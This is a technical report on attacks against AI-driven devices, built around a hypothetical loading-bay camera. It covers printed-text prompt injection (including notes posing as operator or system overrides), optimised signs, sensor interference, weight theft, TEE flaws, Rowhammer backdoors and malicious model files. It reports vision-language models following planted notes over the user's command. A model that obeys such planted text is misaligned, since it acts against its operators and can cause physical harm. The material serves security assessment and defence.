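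A cut set is any set of steps that is enough to reach the attacker's goal. It is minimal if leaving out any step makes the attack fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, call minimal cut sets "minimal attacks". In their example, a thief can get a PIN by stealing a notebook, or by intercepting transactions and breaking weak encryption. Doing all three also works but isn't minimal, because stealing the notebook is enough.

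The loading-bay tree has six minimal cut sets, one for each branch. To protect the gate against every attack in the tree, the controls must remove at least one step from each set. Encrypting the weights does not remove a step from any of them.

Under Schneier's rule for costs, an OR node takes the lowest value among its branches and an AND node takes their sum. The six branches take 6, 3, 21, 32, 185 and 25 days, so the attacker can reach the goal in 3 days. If better training raised the time needed for the printed sheet from 3 days to 60, the goal would still take only 6 days, because the attacker would forge a label instead. Similarly, in Schneier's example of a safe, raising the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000 raises the cost of opening the safe to only $60,000, because threatening the owner is then cheaper.

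The values also depend on the attacker. A driver who works for the haulier may already know a valid pallet number. That driver needs one day for the forged label, and making the model immune to written orders wouldn't change the time needed to reach the goal.

According to Schneider, a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues found that users understood a version of these trees that includes defences and considered it useful. This is a good reason to use trees in a workshop, but it doesn't show that they help teams find more attacks.

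### Where tracing breaks down

Liu and colleagues recommend measuring an attack's success separately at the plan and in the physical outcome, though some devices have no plan to inspect. Suppose that in 100 tests a printed sheet leads a camera's model to plan to open a gate 40 times, and the gate opens 25 times. The planning success rate is 40%, the execution success rate is 25%, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.625. The steps after planning stopped some of the attacks, so the team can look there for the reason.

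An end-to-end policy turns images and instructions directly into movements. Its world state, reasoning and plan may never exist in a readable form, in which case testers can measure only the outcome. If a robot arm swerves whenever a certain patch is in view, testers know how the attack entered and what it did, but they can't easily tell whether the patch changed the policy's estimate of where objects are or its choice of movement.

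Looking inside the model helps only partly because, as Liu and colleagues point out, its internal values have no stable meaning. They also worry that "reasoning" could become an "unfalsifiable catch-all" for attacks that nobody can classify. The analyst may have to treat the whole policy as a single step from observation to action and examine what enters and leaves it. The loading-bay camera is easier to trace because its gate requests are visible, even though its reasoning is hidden.

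A larger system can have too many paths to trace one by one. The number of paths adds up across the branches of an OR node and multiplies across those of an AND node. If an attack has four necessary stages and the attacker can complete each in five ways, it has 5⁴, or 625, minimal cut sets.

If no two branches share a step, a computer can find the cheapest attack quickly by working upwards from the bottom of the diagram. But if both branches of an AND node need the same stolen camera, adding their costs counts the theft twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that computing a minimal attack is NP-hard when branches share steps, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. They reduce the work by analysing independent parts of the diagram separately, and they note that their data structure tends to stay compact in practice.

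People still have to decide which results to study. *How hard can it be?* (2024) suggests that minimal attacks with few steps represent the main threats, but an attack with fewer steps can take longer. In the loading-bay tree, the two-step firmware attack takes 185 days, while the three-step false delivery takes 32. Counting steps also ignores harm, and the firmware attack could do the most. Sorting by attacker effort and impact would be more useful if the estimates are reliable.

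Calculations on an attack tree cover only the branches that the team has drawn. Schneier advises giving the tree to other people to add to, possibly over several months, and admits that an attack may still be missing.

Attack trees also can't represent the loop. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define them as diagrams without cycles, so a path can't return to an earlier step. This hardly matters for the gate, because one wrong opening is enough for the attack to succeed. But for a robot arm that drifts a little further at each decision, the tree has to combine hundreds of passes through the loop into a single step, such as "the arm leaves its safe area". Estimating how likely that step is requires simulating or testing the moving robot.

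## How can the surroundings be used to steer the device?

A passer-by can influence the loading-bay camera only by changing what reaches its sensor. Sometimes the sensor works properly, but the model follows words or symbols as instructions when it should only read them. In other attacks, a printed pattern, light, sound or radio interference corrupts the signal itself. Liu and colleagues distinguish these cases because they need different defences. A better lens would only make written instructions easier to read, while restricting whose instructions the model follows would not stop a laser from blinding the sensor.

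### Written orders that the sensor reads correctly

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) took overhead photographs of a table holding three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note. They gave the photographs to three vision-language models along with a command, such as putting a fruit in the blue basket. Each model returned an item, a basket and a list of steps for a robot arm. The researchers tested 20 adversarial notes and one harmless one with three table layouts and three wordings of the command, repeating each combination ten times on each model, for a total of 5,670 trials.

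The table shows how often the model followed the note. Each range gives the lowest and highest rates across the three wordings of the command.

| What the note did | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled a basket or area | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Announced a new sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety procedure | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
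| Contradicted the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All 20 notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The harmless note had a success rate of zero, so the effect came from the content of the notes, not from the presence of text alone.

Notes containing a new sorting rule worked only when the command also contained a rule. The researchers suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. This puts the loading bay at risk, because the operator's instructions almost certainly contain a rule, such as opening the gate only for pallets on the day's list.

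The overall averages understate the danger because they include notes that never worked, and an attacker would choose the best one. A note posing as an override from the operator succeeded in 80% of trials, averaged over the three models.

In 99.9% of the 1,105 successful trials, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the text and given it priority over the command. Qwen complied in about 90 trials and explicitly rejected the note in roughly 345, about a fifth of the 1,710 attacks that failed against it. It therefore complied in only about one in five of the trials where it mentioned the note, compared with about three in four for GPT-4o. These figures, drawn from Samarakoon and colleagues' own results, don't fit their claim that Qwen complied whenever its explanation mentioned a note. If they are right that Qwen resisted mainly by overlooking the notes, a more eye-catching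 note might defeat it.

The models in this study only judged photographs of a real workspace. No robot arm moved, although Liu and colleagues list the study as a test on a real robot.

*CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI; Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) went further by searching for the sign most likely to work. The method tries different wordings and colours and favours those that most often change the target model's answer. The attacker must know the model's task and instructions and be able to query it, but doesn't need its weights.

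The researchers tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5 8B. Each pair of figures below shows how often the model gave the attacker's preferred answer, first without the sign and then with it. The images in the first three rows were not used to design the sign.

| Task and wrong answer | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a crowded roof for an emergency landing | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
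| Car takes the attacker's action instead of the correct one | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |
| Drone takes a civilian car for a police car | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
| Small real car proceeds towards an obstacle, sign on the obstacle | 4% → 88% | 17% → 54% |
| The same, with the sign beside the route | 4% → 93% | 17% → 42% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the driving images even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. For the real car, the researchers printed the signs, photographed the scene with the car's own camera and recorded the command that the model gave, so the rates count commands rather than collisions.

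Wording made the largest difference. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks with poorly chosen wording succeeded 6% of the time, even with optimised colours. Well-chosen wording succeeded about a quarter of the time in plain black and white, and 73% of the time in optimised colours. In the test on a real car, GPT-4o's explanation included a statement that the car might hit something if it moved forward, followed by the sign as a reason to proceed.

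GPT-4o was easier to steer than InternVL, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading of text. Neither study tested a model as small as the two-billion-parameter one that would fit the loading-bay camera. Such a model might miss some written instructions, but its maker will have trained it to read print on pallets.

Filtering out suspicious text wouldn't solve the problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, even a harmless sentence may be one that shouldn't override the user's goal. "Use bay 4", for example, is an ordinary thing to find on a warehouse wall. Samarakoon and colleagues stopped every attack by covering all the text in the image, but a camera that did this couldn't read a pallet label. Telling the model to ignore written orders cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 27% to 6.7%, though two notes still worked every time under one wording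 of the command. There are also some signs a device should follow, and Burbano and colleagues give the example of road workers directing a driverless car.

### Signals that an attacker corrupts

Attacks on sensors predate the models that now depend on them. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ultrasound could carry inaudible spoken commands to a microphone, and Sugawara and colleagues did something similar with a laser in 2020. That work generally tested one sensor at a time. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated how eight known attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones, affect a vision-language-action model that moves a robot.

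| Attack | Weakness | What the model receives | At the loading bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser blinding | Strong light saturates the sensor | A washed-out image | Possible |
| Projected image | The lens admits any light that reaches it | Shapes that aren't there | Possible, probably easier after dark |
| Flickering laser | Many sensors record an image row by row | Coloured stripes | Possible |
| Radio interference (two attacks) | It disturbs image data on its way to the processor | Stripes, or parts of two frames joined together | Needs a transmitter near the camera |
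| Ultrasonic blur | Sound shakes the motion sensor used to steady the image | A blurred image | Only if the camera has stabilisation |
| Ultrasonic noise | It overloads the microphone | No usable instruction | Only with a microphone |
| Hidden speech by laser or ultrasound | The microphone converts it into an audio signal | A false instruction | Only with a microphone |

Lu and colleagues recorded or modelled the effect of each attack, reproduced it in the robot simulator LIBERO and tested four models there: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. They applied each camera attack at three strengths. They then used the settings found in the simulator to attack a real Franka Panda arm, equipped with two cameras and a microphone, as it moved blocks. The models were vulnerable, but how vulnerable depended on the attack, the task and the model's design. The tests on the arm supported the simulated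 results. Adding attacked examples to the training data made the models more robust while preserving their performance on clean data.

The researchers measured the task success rate, which falls by the same amount whether the arm drops a block or carries it where the attacker wanted. The results show that an attacker can stop a robot from doing its job, but are much weaker evidence about whether the attacker can choose what it does instead. The simulated voice attacks also favour the attacker. To simulate a jammed microphone, the researchers removed the instruction, which assumes that the jamming worked completely. The false instruction told the robot not to move.

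If a laser blinded the loading-bay camera, the model would fail to read a label and the gate would stay shut. Blocking the bay is a harm, but it doesn't let anyone steal a pallet. To open the gate, an attacker would have to show the camera a readable and valid pallet number. They might do this with a projector, but a sheet of paper would also work.

Printed patches come closer to steering the device. A patch is a pattern that an attacker's software has optimised to push a model towards a wrong output, and it may look like noise to a person. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested three recent patch attacks, including one called VLA-Hijack, on OpenVLA and π0 in the LIBERO simulator. Patches optimised on one group of tasks also lowered success on others. A model's design limits which attacks can be reused against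 it. Some attacks exploit the way OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed set of values, so they can't be applied directly to π0, which generates a continuous series of movements.

Patches did poorly against a vision-language model that reasons in words. Burbano and colleagues used full access to LLaVA-1.6's weights to design a patch for the drone-landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time. One covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time, but is too large to hide. They argue that step-by-step reasoning makes it harder for a patch to force a particular final answer. Comparing the patches with their signs isn't quite fair, because they tested the signs on different models.

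### Getting an answer is easier than getting a movement

Most of these experiments measure a model's answers, but research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent, shows that an answer doesn't always lead to a movement. Liu and colleagues name at least three conditions for physical success: the model has to accept the malicious request, the planner has to produce a plan that serves it, and the robot has to be able to carry out that plan. The usual jailbreak success rate covers only the first. An accepted request can still fail because the object is out of reach, a collision limit stops the arm, the robot lacks the skill, or the situation differs from what the plan assumed.

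Three studies on robots address the gap between a model's responses and a robot's actions. BadRobot emphasised that a model's verbal refusal does not guarantee safe actions. RoboPAIR automated the search for prompts that make a robot act unsafely. Both included tests in simulation and on real robots. POEX, which used simulation, required attacks to produce a plan that the robot's skills could execute. Liu and colleagues conclude that counting every non-refusal as a successful physical attack systematically overstates the risk.

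Samarakoon and colleagues illustrate the threat with a note on a coffee-cup lid that would make the model plan to extend a robot arm fully beside a person. The arm's joint limits, speed limits and obstacle detection might prevent the movement, but the researchers didn't test them.

Refusal rates can also understate the risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an instruction with no harmful words can lead to a dangerous movement, because text filters don't check the device's reach, surroundings or hardware limits. A model would have no obvious reason to refuse a request to close a gate, even if someone were standing under it.

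At the loading bay, unusually few steps separate the model's answer from the gate's movement. A robot arm has to complete a sequence of movements, any of which can fail, whereas the gate opens on one command that the motor carries out many times a day. After the model answers, the main obstacle is the decision code's check against the day's list, so checks on the action itself matter a great deal here.

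### Do these attacks fail outside the laboratory?

Laboratory tests may overstate how well these attacks work, because they give the attacker a clear view, steady light and a cooperative target. Some results support this concern. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing image, 84% succeeded on those images but only 48% on new ones. Liu and colleagues note that a physical attack has to work despite changes in angle, distance, lighting, obstruction, movement and the camera's automatic exposure.

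A camera that can read a genuine label can also read an instruction printed in letters of the same size at the same distance. Suppose the camera's view is 6 metres wide at the lorry, and the software shrinks each frame to 672 pixels across. Each pixel then covers about 9 mm, so digits 2 cm high would be about two pixels tall and unreadable. To read the label, the designers would have to zoom in, move the camera closer or keep more pixels, which would make the instruction readable too. This argument doesn't extend to patches, whose effect may depend on fine detail that a label doesn't need.

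Burbano and colleagues photographed their simulated streets and roofs from randomly chosen positions and tilts. With GPT-4o, a landing sign designed to work across several images succeeded 73% of the time on those images and 71% on new ones. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in two simulated environments for a method that also searches for the best place to put the text. The loading-bay camera is an easier target than a drone because it never moves, so a sign that works from only one angle may be enough.

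**Lighting.** The photographs from the real car were taken in both good and poor light. With a digital rain filter, the rate for Burbano's signs fell from 91% to 80% for the false police car with GPT-4o, but rose from 52% to 63% for the landing sign with InternVL. Digital filters are a weak substitute for real weather. An older study, *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), simulated brightness by multiplying the pixel values, which leaves out glare and moving shadows. Attackers can also use light directly. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that lighting attacks work on vision-language models in both physical and digital tests. Training a model to cope with changing light may have a drawback, since *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) links such robustness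 in robot models to blindness to colour.

**Motion.** The best evidence that signs can steer a moving device comes from a simulated drone that kept flying while the model chose where to land. It always landed on the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign, even though the drone's height, angle and lighting changed during the flight. However, the researchers replayed the same flight path in every run. Lu and colleagues attacked a real arm while it was moving, but they used sensor attacks instead of signs. Motion matters less at the gate because the lorry stops and waits there.

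None of these tests changed one condition at a time on a real device, so a designer can't use them to work out how far away a sign stops working. The objection is fairly convincing for patches but weak for readable text, because that attack relies on the camera's ability to read text, which it needs for normal operation.

### Text that stays after the visitor leaves

Text on a sheet of paper can normally influence a device only until someone takes the sheet down, unless the device saves the text. Suppose the camera's maker lets the model write a summary of each shift and read recent summaries before each decision. A visitor holds up a written claim that lorries from a certain firm are exempt from checks. The model includes the claim in its summary without recording that it came from a sheet of paper. The next morning, the model reads the summary and treats the claim as fact. If the gate then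 opens for the wrong lorry, the camera frame from that moment will show nothing unusual.

Liu and colleagues warn that automatic summaries can make planted text persist. They base this mostly on reasoning about how such systems work. In one experiment in their survey, altering a few of the worked examples given to a model could make it write faulty robot programs when a trigger appeared, without any change to its weights. This shows that corrupted context can be dangerous, but the experiment didn't test text that a device captured by camera, saved and later read again.

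The loading-bay camera keeps no memory between lorries, so this attack wouldn't work on it today, but two simpler kinds of persistent attack would. A small sticker on a pillar in the camera's fixed view appears in every frame until a worker removes it. If the lookup tool returns the notes that hauliers type when they book a delivery, a haulier could also write an instruction there days before the lorry arrives. Returning only the pallet number and a yes or no would prevent this second attack.

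### What this means for the printed-text route

In the illustrative assessment of the camera, the printed-sheet attack scored 8 points under ISO/SAE 21434, which made its feasibility high. The experiments covered several versions of the attack, which don't all get the same score. These scores are also judgements that another team could dispute.

| Version | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
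|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note, as in Samarakoon and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | High |
| Optimised sign, as in Burbano and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 18 | Medium |
| Printed patch | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| Laser or radio interference, as in Lu and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium |

The plain note lowers the original score because writing one takes no technical skill. The optimised sign scores 7 for knowledge because its designer has to know the operator's instructions. The sign's medium feasibility rating applies only to the first person who makes one. Breier and Hou recommend rating the attack for someone repeating it. That person already has a finished sign to copy and needs only a printer and a few minutes in the bay, so feasibility is high.

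The adversarial patch shouldn't change the rating, because patches have performed weakly against models that reason in words. Laser and radio attacks shouldn't change it either, because they mostly threaten to keep the gate shut, which is a different damage scenario. The jailbreak studies suggest checking what happens after the model answers, which here depends mostly on whether the lookup tool can list the day's deliveries. A sticker or a booking note would widen the attacker's window of opportunity from easy to unlimited, which takes one point off the score.

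The points method has no factor for how often an attack works. A note that succeeds 5% of the time gets the same score as one that succeeds 80% of the time, and published success rates cover that range. The vendor can measure the rate for its own model by showing a camera several dozen printed notes at the real distance, by day and by night, and counting how often the gate opens. The rating should stay high unless the vendor has run this test.

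## How can the model, its software and its chip be attacked?

An attacker with a printed sheet reaches the model through the camera's lens. A thief with the camera on a bench, or an intruder already running software on it, can instead attack the model, its software and its chip directly. They may want a copy of the weights, a model that misbehaves when triggered, or control of the camera. These attacks range from an afternoon's work with a cable to weeks in a laboratory, and that difference should affect how much a vendor spends on stopping each one.

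### Copying the weights

The easiest way to steal a model is to copy its file. If the loading-bay camera stores its weights unencrypted, a thief can get an exact copy by reading the storage chip, without knowing anything about AI. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, used a similar approach on the Wyze Cam, an easily obtained home camera. They started with the firmware, then attacked the person detector that runs on the camera.

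Encrypting the model file doesn't protect the weights while the model runs. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for protecting models on an NPU, therefore restricts debugging and blocks the operating system from accessing the NPU memory that holds the model.

A thief who can read neither the model file nor the memory may still be able to recover the model's weights by measuring the chip's faint electromagnetic signals, which vary with the numbers it is processing. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) used these signals to recover weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano.

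Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The chip builds this total in steps, and the first few steps depend on very few weights. An attacker who knows the input x₁ can try every possible value of w₁, predict the signal strength for each, and see which prediction best matches the measurements. Attackers often assume that the signal grows with the number of ones in the binary result. Suppose the inputs are 1, 3 and 5. A weight of 3 gives 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four ones in binary. A weight of 5 gives 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three ones. If the measured signals are weak, weak and strong, the weight is probably 3. The attacker then uses this weight to work out w₂ from the next step.

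The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the attack on the Jetson Nano needed about 15 million recordings because real measurements are so noisy. The table shows the times Horvath and colleagues report when the device processes one image at a time.

| Stage | Jetson Nano, 16-bit weights | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the signals | 10 days | 1 day |
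| Aligning the recordings | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Working out each weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The last row matters most for a large model. At five minutes per weight, attacking a small classifier with five million weights would take about 48 years on one machine, or 17 days on a thousand. Attacking a vision-language model with two billion weights would take about 19 years on a thousand machines. Horvath and colleagues consider models of moderate size well within reach of a well-resourced attacker, which seems right. The model that reads pallet labels is much larger, though a faster method of analysis could bring it within reach too.

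The attacker also needs to open the device, practise on identical hardware and know the model's architecture (the types, sizes and order of its layers). They must know the exact inputs too, and for 8-bit weights they must choose those inputs. This is difficult with a camera, because holding a picture in front of the lens doesn't reveal the exact pixel values that reach the model. The attacker would have to feed in images electronically or read the frames from memory.

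Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines on preventing physical access, which is difficult to do for a camera on an outside wall.

### An architecture is not a copy of the model

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) measured the same kind of signal from Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. Their attack recovers the type of each layer and its settings, such as the number and size of its filters, but not the weights. They tested it on well-known image models, including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50, and report an accuracy of 99.91%.

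The attack identifies the model one layer at a time. For each unknown layer, the attacker runs candidate layers on the same chip, compares their signals with those of the unknown layer, and keeps the best match. The attack can identify models that nobody has measured before because it does not require training a recognition system on every possible architecture in advance.

NC State News' *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes the result as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. The attack recovers the model's architecture but not its weights, so the thief would still have to train the copy or recover the weights some other way. The 99.91% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the copy gives the same answers as the original. If the camera's vendor started from a public model, the architecture was already public.

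The attack also requires extensive access to the device. Kurian and colleagues assume an attacker who can measure the chip while it runs, load other models onto the device, and set the target model's weights to zero. They removed the fan and heat sink and scanned the chip with a motorised probe. The journalist Nate Nelson says the equipment costs many thousands of dollars. The researchers informed Google and said their next step was to develop countermeasures.

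Their review of earlier work shows that theft often stops short of a full copy. Of the 19 previous attacks it lists, only seven recovered any weight values, and one of those recovered only the first two layers of a network. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes an attack on the Edge TPU that instead recovers the model's inputs, which at the loading bay would be the footage. A thief with the camera on a bench would gain little from this attack, because it would recover only images of the bench.

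### Hiding part of the model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that the main operating system cannot read or change. Keeping the whole model inside one would hide the weights from an attacker who had taken over the rest of the camera. But most TEEs are too slow and have too little memory to run a large language model, so designers often run the heavy arithmetic on the accelerator and only a small part of the work in the TEE.

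Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, describe how these schemes developed. Early ones put the most sensitive layers in the TEE, which left the other layers exposed. Some newer ones store the weights in a secret shuffled order that only the TEE knows. To avoid revealing that order, the TEE adds random noise to the data before sending it to the accelerator. Leaving out the shuffling, if a is the data, m the noise and W the weights, the accelerator calculates:

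(a + m)W = aW + mW

The TEE subtracts mW to leave aW, the required result. However, calculating mW for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE is meant to avoid. Designers therefore prepare a few noise vectors in advance, store the product of each with W, and have the TEE mix the vectors in new proportions for every request. The TEE can then find mW for the mixture by adding the stored products in the same proportions.

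This shortcut breaks the protection, because mixtures of a few vectors can only vary in a few directions. Suppose all the noise consists of multiples of (1, 1, 0). Adding seven times that vector to the data (5, 3, 2) gives (12, 10, 2). The first number is still 2 more than the second, and this holds whatever multiple the TEE chooses. With more stored vectors, the attacker has to observe more requests, but some relationship of this kind survives as long as there are fewer vectors than numbers in the data.

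Saini and colleagues used this flaw to recover the secret order and the weights it protected. Recovering one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters. The attacker needs full control of the operating system and the accelerator, but no probe or laboratory, and the TEE stays intact.

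A related attack defeats the integrity checks in two schemes, Soter and TSQP. Their TEEs mix test inputs with known answers into the real data, so an accelerator that returns altered results should fail some of the tests. Because the tests are mixtures of a few stored examples, the attacker can identify them, answer them correctly and alter everything else. On the camera, an intruder could change how the model reads a label without failing any check.

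A vendor that advertises partial shielding should therefore be able to say whether its product generates fresh noise for every request. If it does, the buyer should expect the model to run more slowly.

The more complete solution is to extend the protected area to the accelerator. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, does this, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) calls it a poor fit for edge devices, which don't have chips of that class. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 designs for protecting accelerators. Only four came from industry, 43 worked with just one type of accelerator, and many didn't encrypt memory and so couldn't resist physical attacks. A camera maker is therefore unlikely to find a suitable design it can buy off the shelf.

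Even encrypted memory wouldn't stop the electromagnetic attack, because the accelerator has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

### Changing the weights

To make the gate open on cue, an attacker has to change the model. The easiest way is to replace the model file, which works if the camera accepts files through the update channel or the service port without checking a signature.

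The replacement would probably contain a backdoor. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, define this as a change that leaves the model accurate on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's chosen result when a trigger appears. In their example, a model reads speed limits correctly but mistakes any sign with the trigger for a stop sign. An attacker can also plant a backdoor earlier by adding doctored examples to the training data. The vendor then signs the backdoored model, so it passes the camera's signature check.

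OneFlip, an attack by Li, Meng and colleagues, plants a backdoor by changing a single bit of the model while it is in memory. It needs neither access to the training nor a new file. It relies on Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that lets a program disturb a row of cells by repeatedly accessing the rows next to it. The program can change data this way without having permission to write to it.

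Changing one bit can greatly alter a weight because of how computers store numbers. A 32-bit weight has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction. If the weight is 0.75, changing the last bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 doubles it to 1.5. Most inputs will still give the same answer, because thousands of other weights also contribute. But an attacker can design a trigger that strongly activates the feature this weight multiplies, to push the model towards the wrong label.

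According to *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip*, on average the trigger worked 99.6% of the time and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.06%. If that drop is in percentage points, a vendor testing the altered model on 10,000 pallet labels would see about six extra errors. The tests used a 16 GB Samsung DDR3 memory module and an 8 GB Hynix DDR4 module.

The attack has demanding preconditions. Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, notes that the attacker needs access to the model and must launch the attack from the machine that runs it. The memory must also be susceptible to Rowhammer. Johnivan quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the practical risk remains low", although they have released code that automates the process.

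For the loading-bay camera, the risk is probably even lower. If the accelerator has its own memory, as in the Raspberry Pi tests, a program on the main processor may be unable to disturb the weights in use. An intruder who can already run programs on the camera may also have easier ways to open the gate.

OneFlip works on full-precision models, whereas edge devices often use quantised ones, which store each weight in fewer bits. A vendor shouldn't rely on quantisation for protection, because *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduced SoleFlip, which does the same to quantised models.

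A signature check doesn't detect a bit flip in memory, because the camera checks the file when loading it and the bit changes afterwards. The stored file stays genuine, so restarting the camera would reload the original weights and remove both the backdoor and the evidence. Checking the weights repeatedly in memory would catch this change, but not Frameflip, the attack in Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*. Frameflip flips a bit in the code that runs the model, which degrades the model's results without changing any weights.

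### A model file can attack the software that reads it

A model file can be used to attack the runtime, even though people tend to think of it as a harmless list of numbers. The runtime has to parse the file before it can use the numbers. The file begins with information about its contents, such as the number of weight tables and the size of each, which the runtime uses to calculate how much memory to reserve.

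An attacker can put false sizes in that information. For example, a file might declare a table with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. Multiplying them gives 2³², which is one more than a 32-bit counter can hold, so the counter wraps round to zero. A parser that doesn't check for this would reserve no memory and then write the table over whatever was already there. In the worst case, the attacker can use this to run their own code. The model never runs, so testing its answers wouldn't reveal the problem.

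Flaws in this kind of software are common enough to plan for. At the DEF CON 34 security conference in August 2026, researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, a popular open-source runtime for language models. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, describes them as critical memory-safety flaws, the same general class as the invented example.

*Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) had already reported a similar experience with Ollama, another program for running models locally. Ollama loads untrusted files in GGUF, a common model format. Ventuzelo's list of possible targets includes the GGUF parser, the program's network interface, its connections to the online registry that supplies models, and the boundary between its Go code and its code in C, a language that leaves memory safety to the programmer. An audit lasting a few months found seven vulnerabilities, including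 one where a malicious reply from a registry could make the program run out of memory.

The response to the audit is as worrying as the flaws, because several reports went unassessed for months and some fixes were incomplete or unannounced. A camera maker that updates its runtime only when it sees a security notice would miss the unannounced fixes, and a device that goes years without updates would miss every fix.

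The attacker needs a way to get a file or a network request to the runtime. The supplier insider has one, and so does a network intruder if the camera accepts unsigned model files. Checking a signature helps only if the camera does so before the parser reads any of the file. A valid signature also proves only who signed the file. If the vendor downloads a malicious public model and its tools convert and sign it without checking the declared sizes, every camera will accept the model.

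### The accelerator as a confused deputy

Operating systems keep programs apart by controlling which memory each one can use. On the loading-bay camera, a program that displays a status page shouldn't be able to read the cloud credential or change the delivery list held by the decision code. The main processor enforces this by checking every memory access against a separate map for each program.

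An accelerator often reads and writes memory directly, without going through those checks. This allows a confused deputy attack, in which someone without authority gets a more privileged component to act for them. For example, a program that can't read the credential instructs the accelerator to process an "image" at the credential's address. If nothing checks whether the program is allowed to use that address, the accelerator fetches the data and writes the result where the program can read it. A program can also use the accelerator to overwrite memory that belongs to another program or to the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system.

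Danduri and Machiry (2026), in *Speed Kills*, looked for this weakness in accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. They used conventional analysis, with help from a language model, to extract the relevant details from each vendor's software. The attack was feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that the weakness affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices. The device estimate counts devices with a vulnerable chip, many of which may never run a program that an attacker controls.

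An earlier talk by Danduri, also called *Speed Kills*, explains the cause using an NXP chip. The application, the kernel and the accelerator share memory so data doesn't have to pass through the kernel each time. The accelerator uses a single memory map for all programs and doesn't track which program sent which command. Protecting the kernel's memory would therefore still leave programs exposed to one another. Danduri describes these choices as shortcuts vendors took to make models run faster.

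The attacker must either run a program on the device that has permission to use the accelerator or take over one that already does. On the camera, the obvious program to take over is the model runtime. A malformed model file could give the attacker control of the runtime. They could then use the accelerator to gain access to the kernel and drive the gate motor without going through the decision code. Neither step requires stealing a signing key. This route is an inference from separate findings, and nobody has demonstrated it on a device like this one.

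Many systems have an IOMMU, a unit that checks memory accesses by devices other than the main processor. It separates memory only in whole pages, which are fixed-size blocks (Cheng et al., 2025). If a credential and an image buffer share a page, the IOMMU can't allow access to one and refuse it to the other. It also needs separate settings for each program, or it will treat every request from the accelerator alike.

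Danduri proposes two places for the missing check. The driver could inspect each set of commands before passing it on, but vendors may have to open up the closed-source code that builds those commands. Alternatively, the accelerator could send each address to the main processor for confirmation. Danduri and Machiry tested on-demand checking of requests in a simulator and found that it slowed programs by about 15%. In an unverified, machine-extracted list of their results, the slowdown ranges from 0.56% for a matrix multiplication to 47.46% for MobileNetV2, an image classifier. If these figures are right, the slowdown could be much greater than 15% for the kind of work a camera does.

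The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are tracked as CVE-2025-66425. A camera maker can't tell from the acknowledgement whether its own chip has a fix, so it should ask which driver version checks the addresses.

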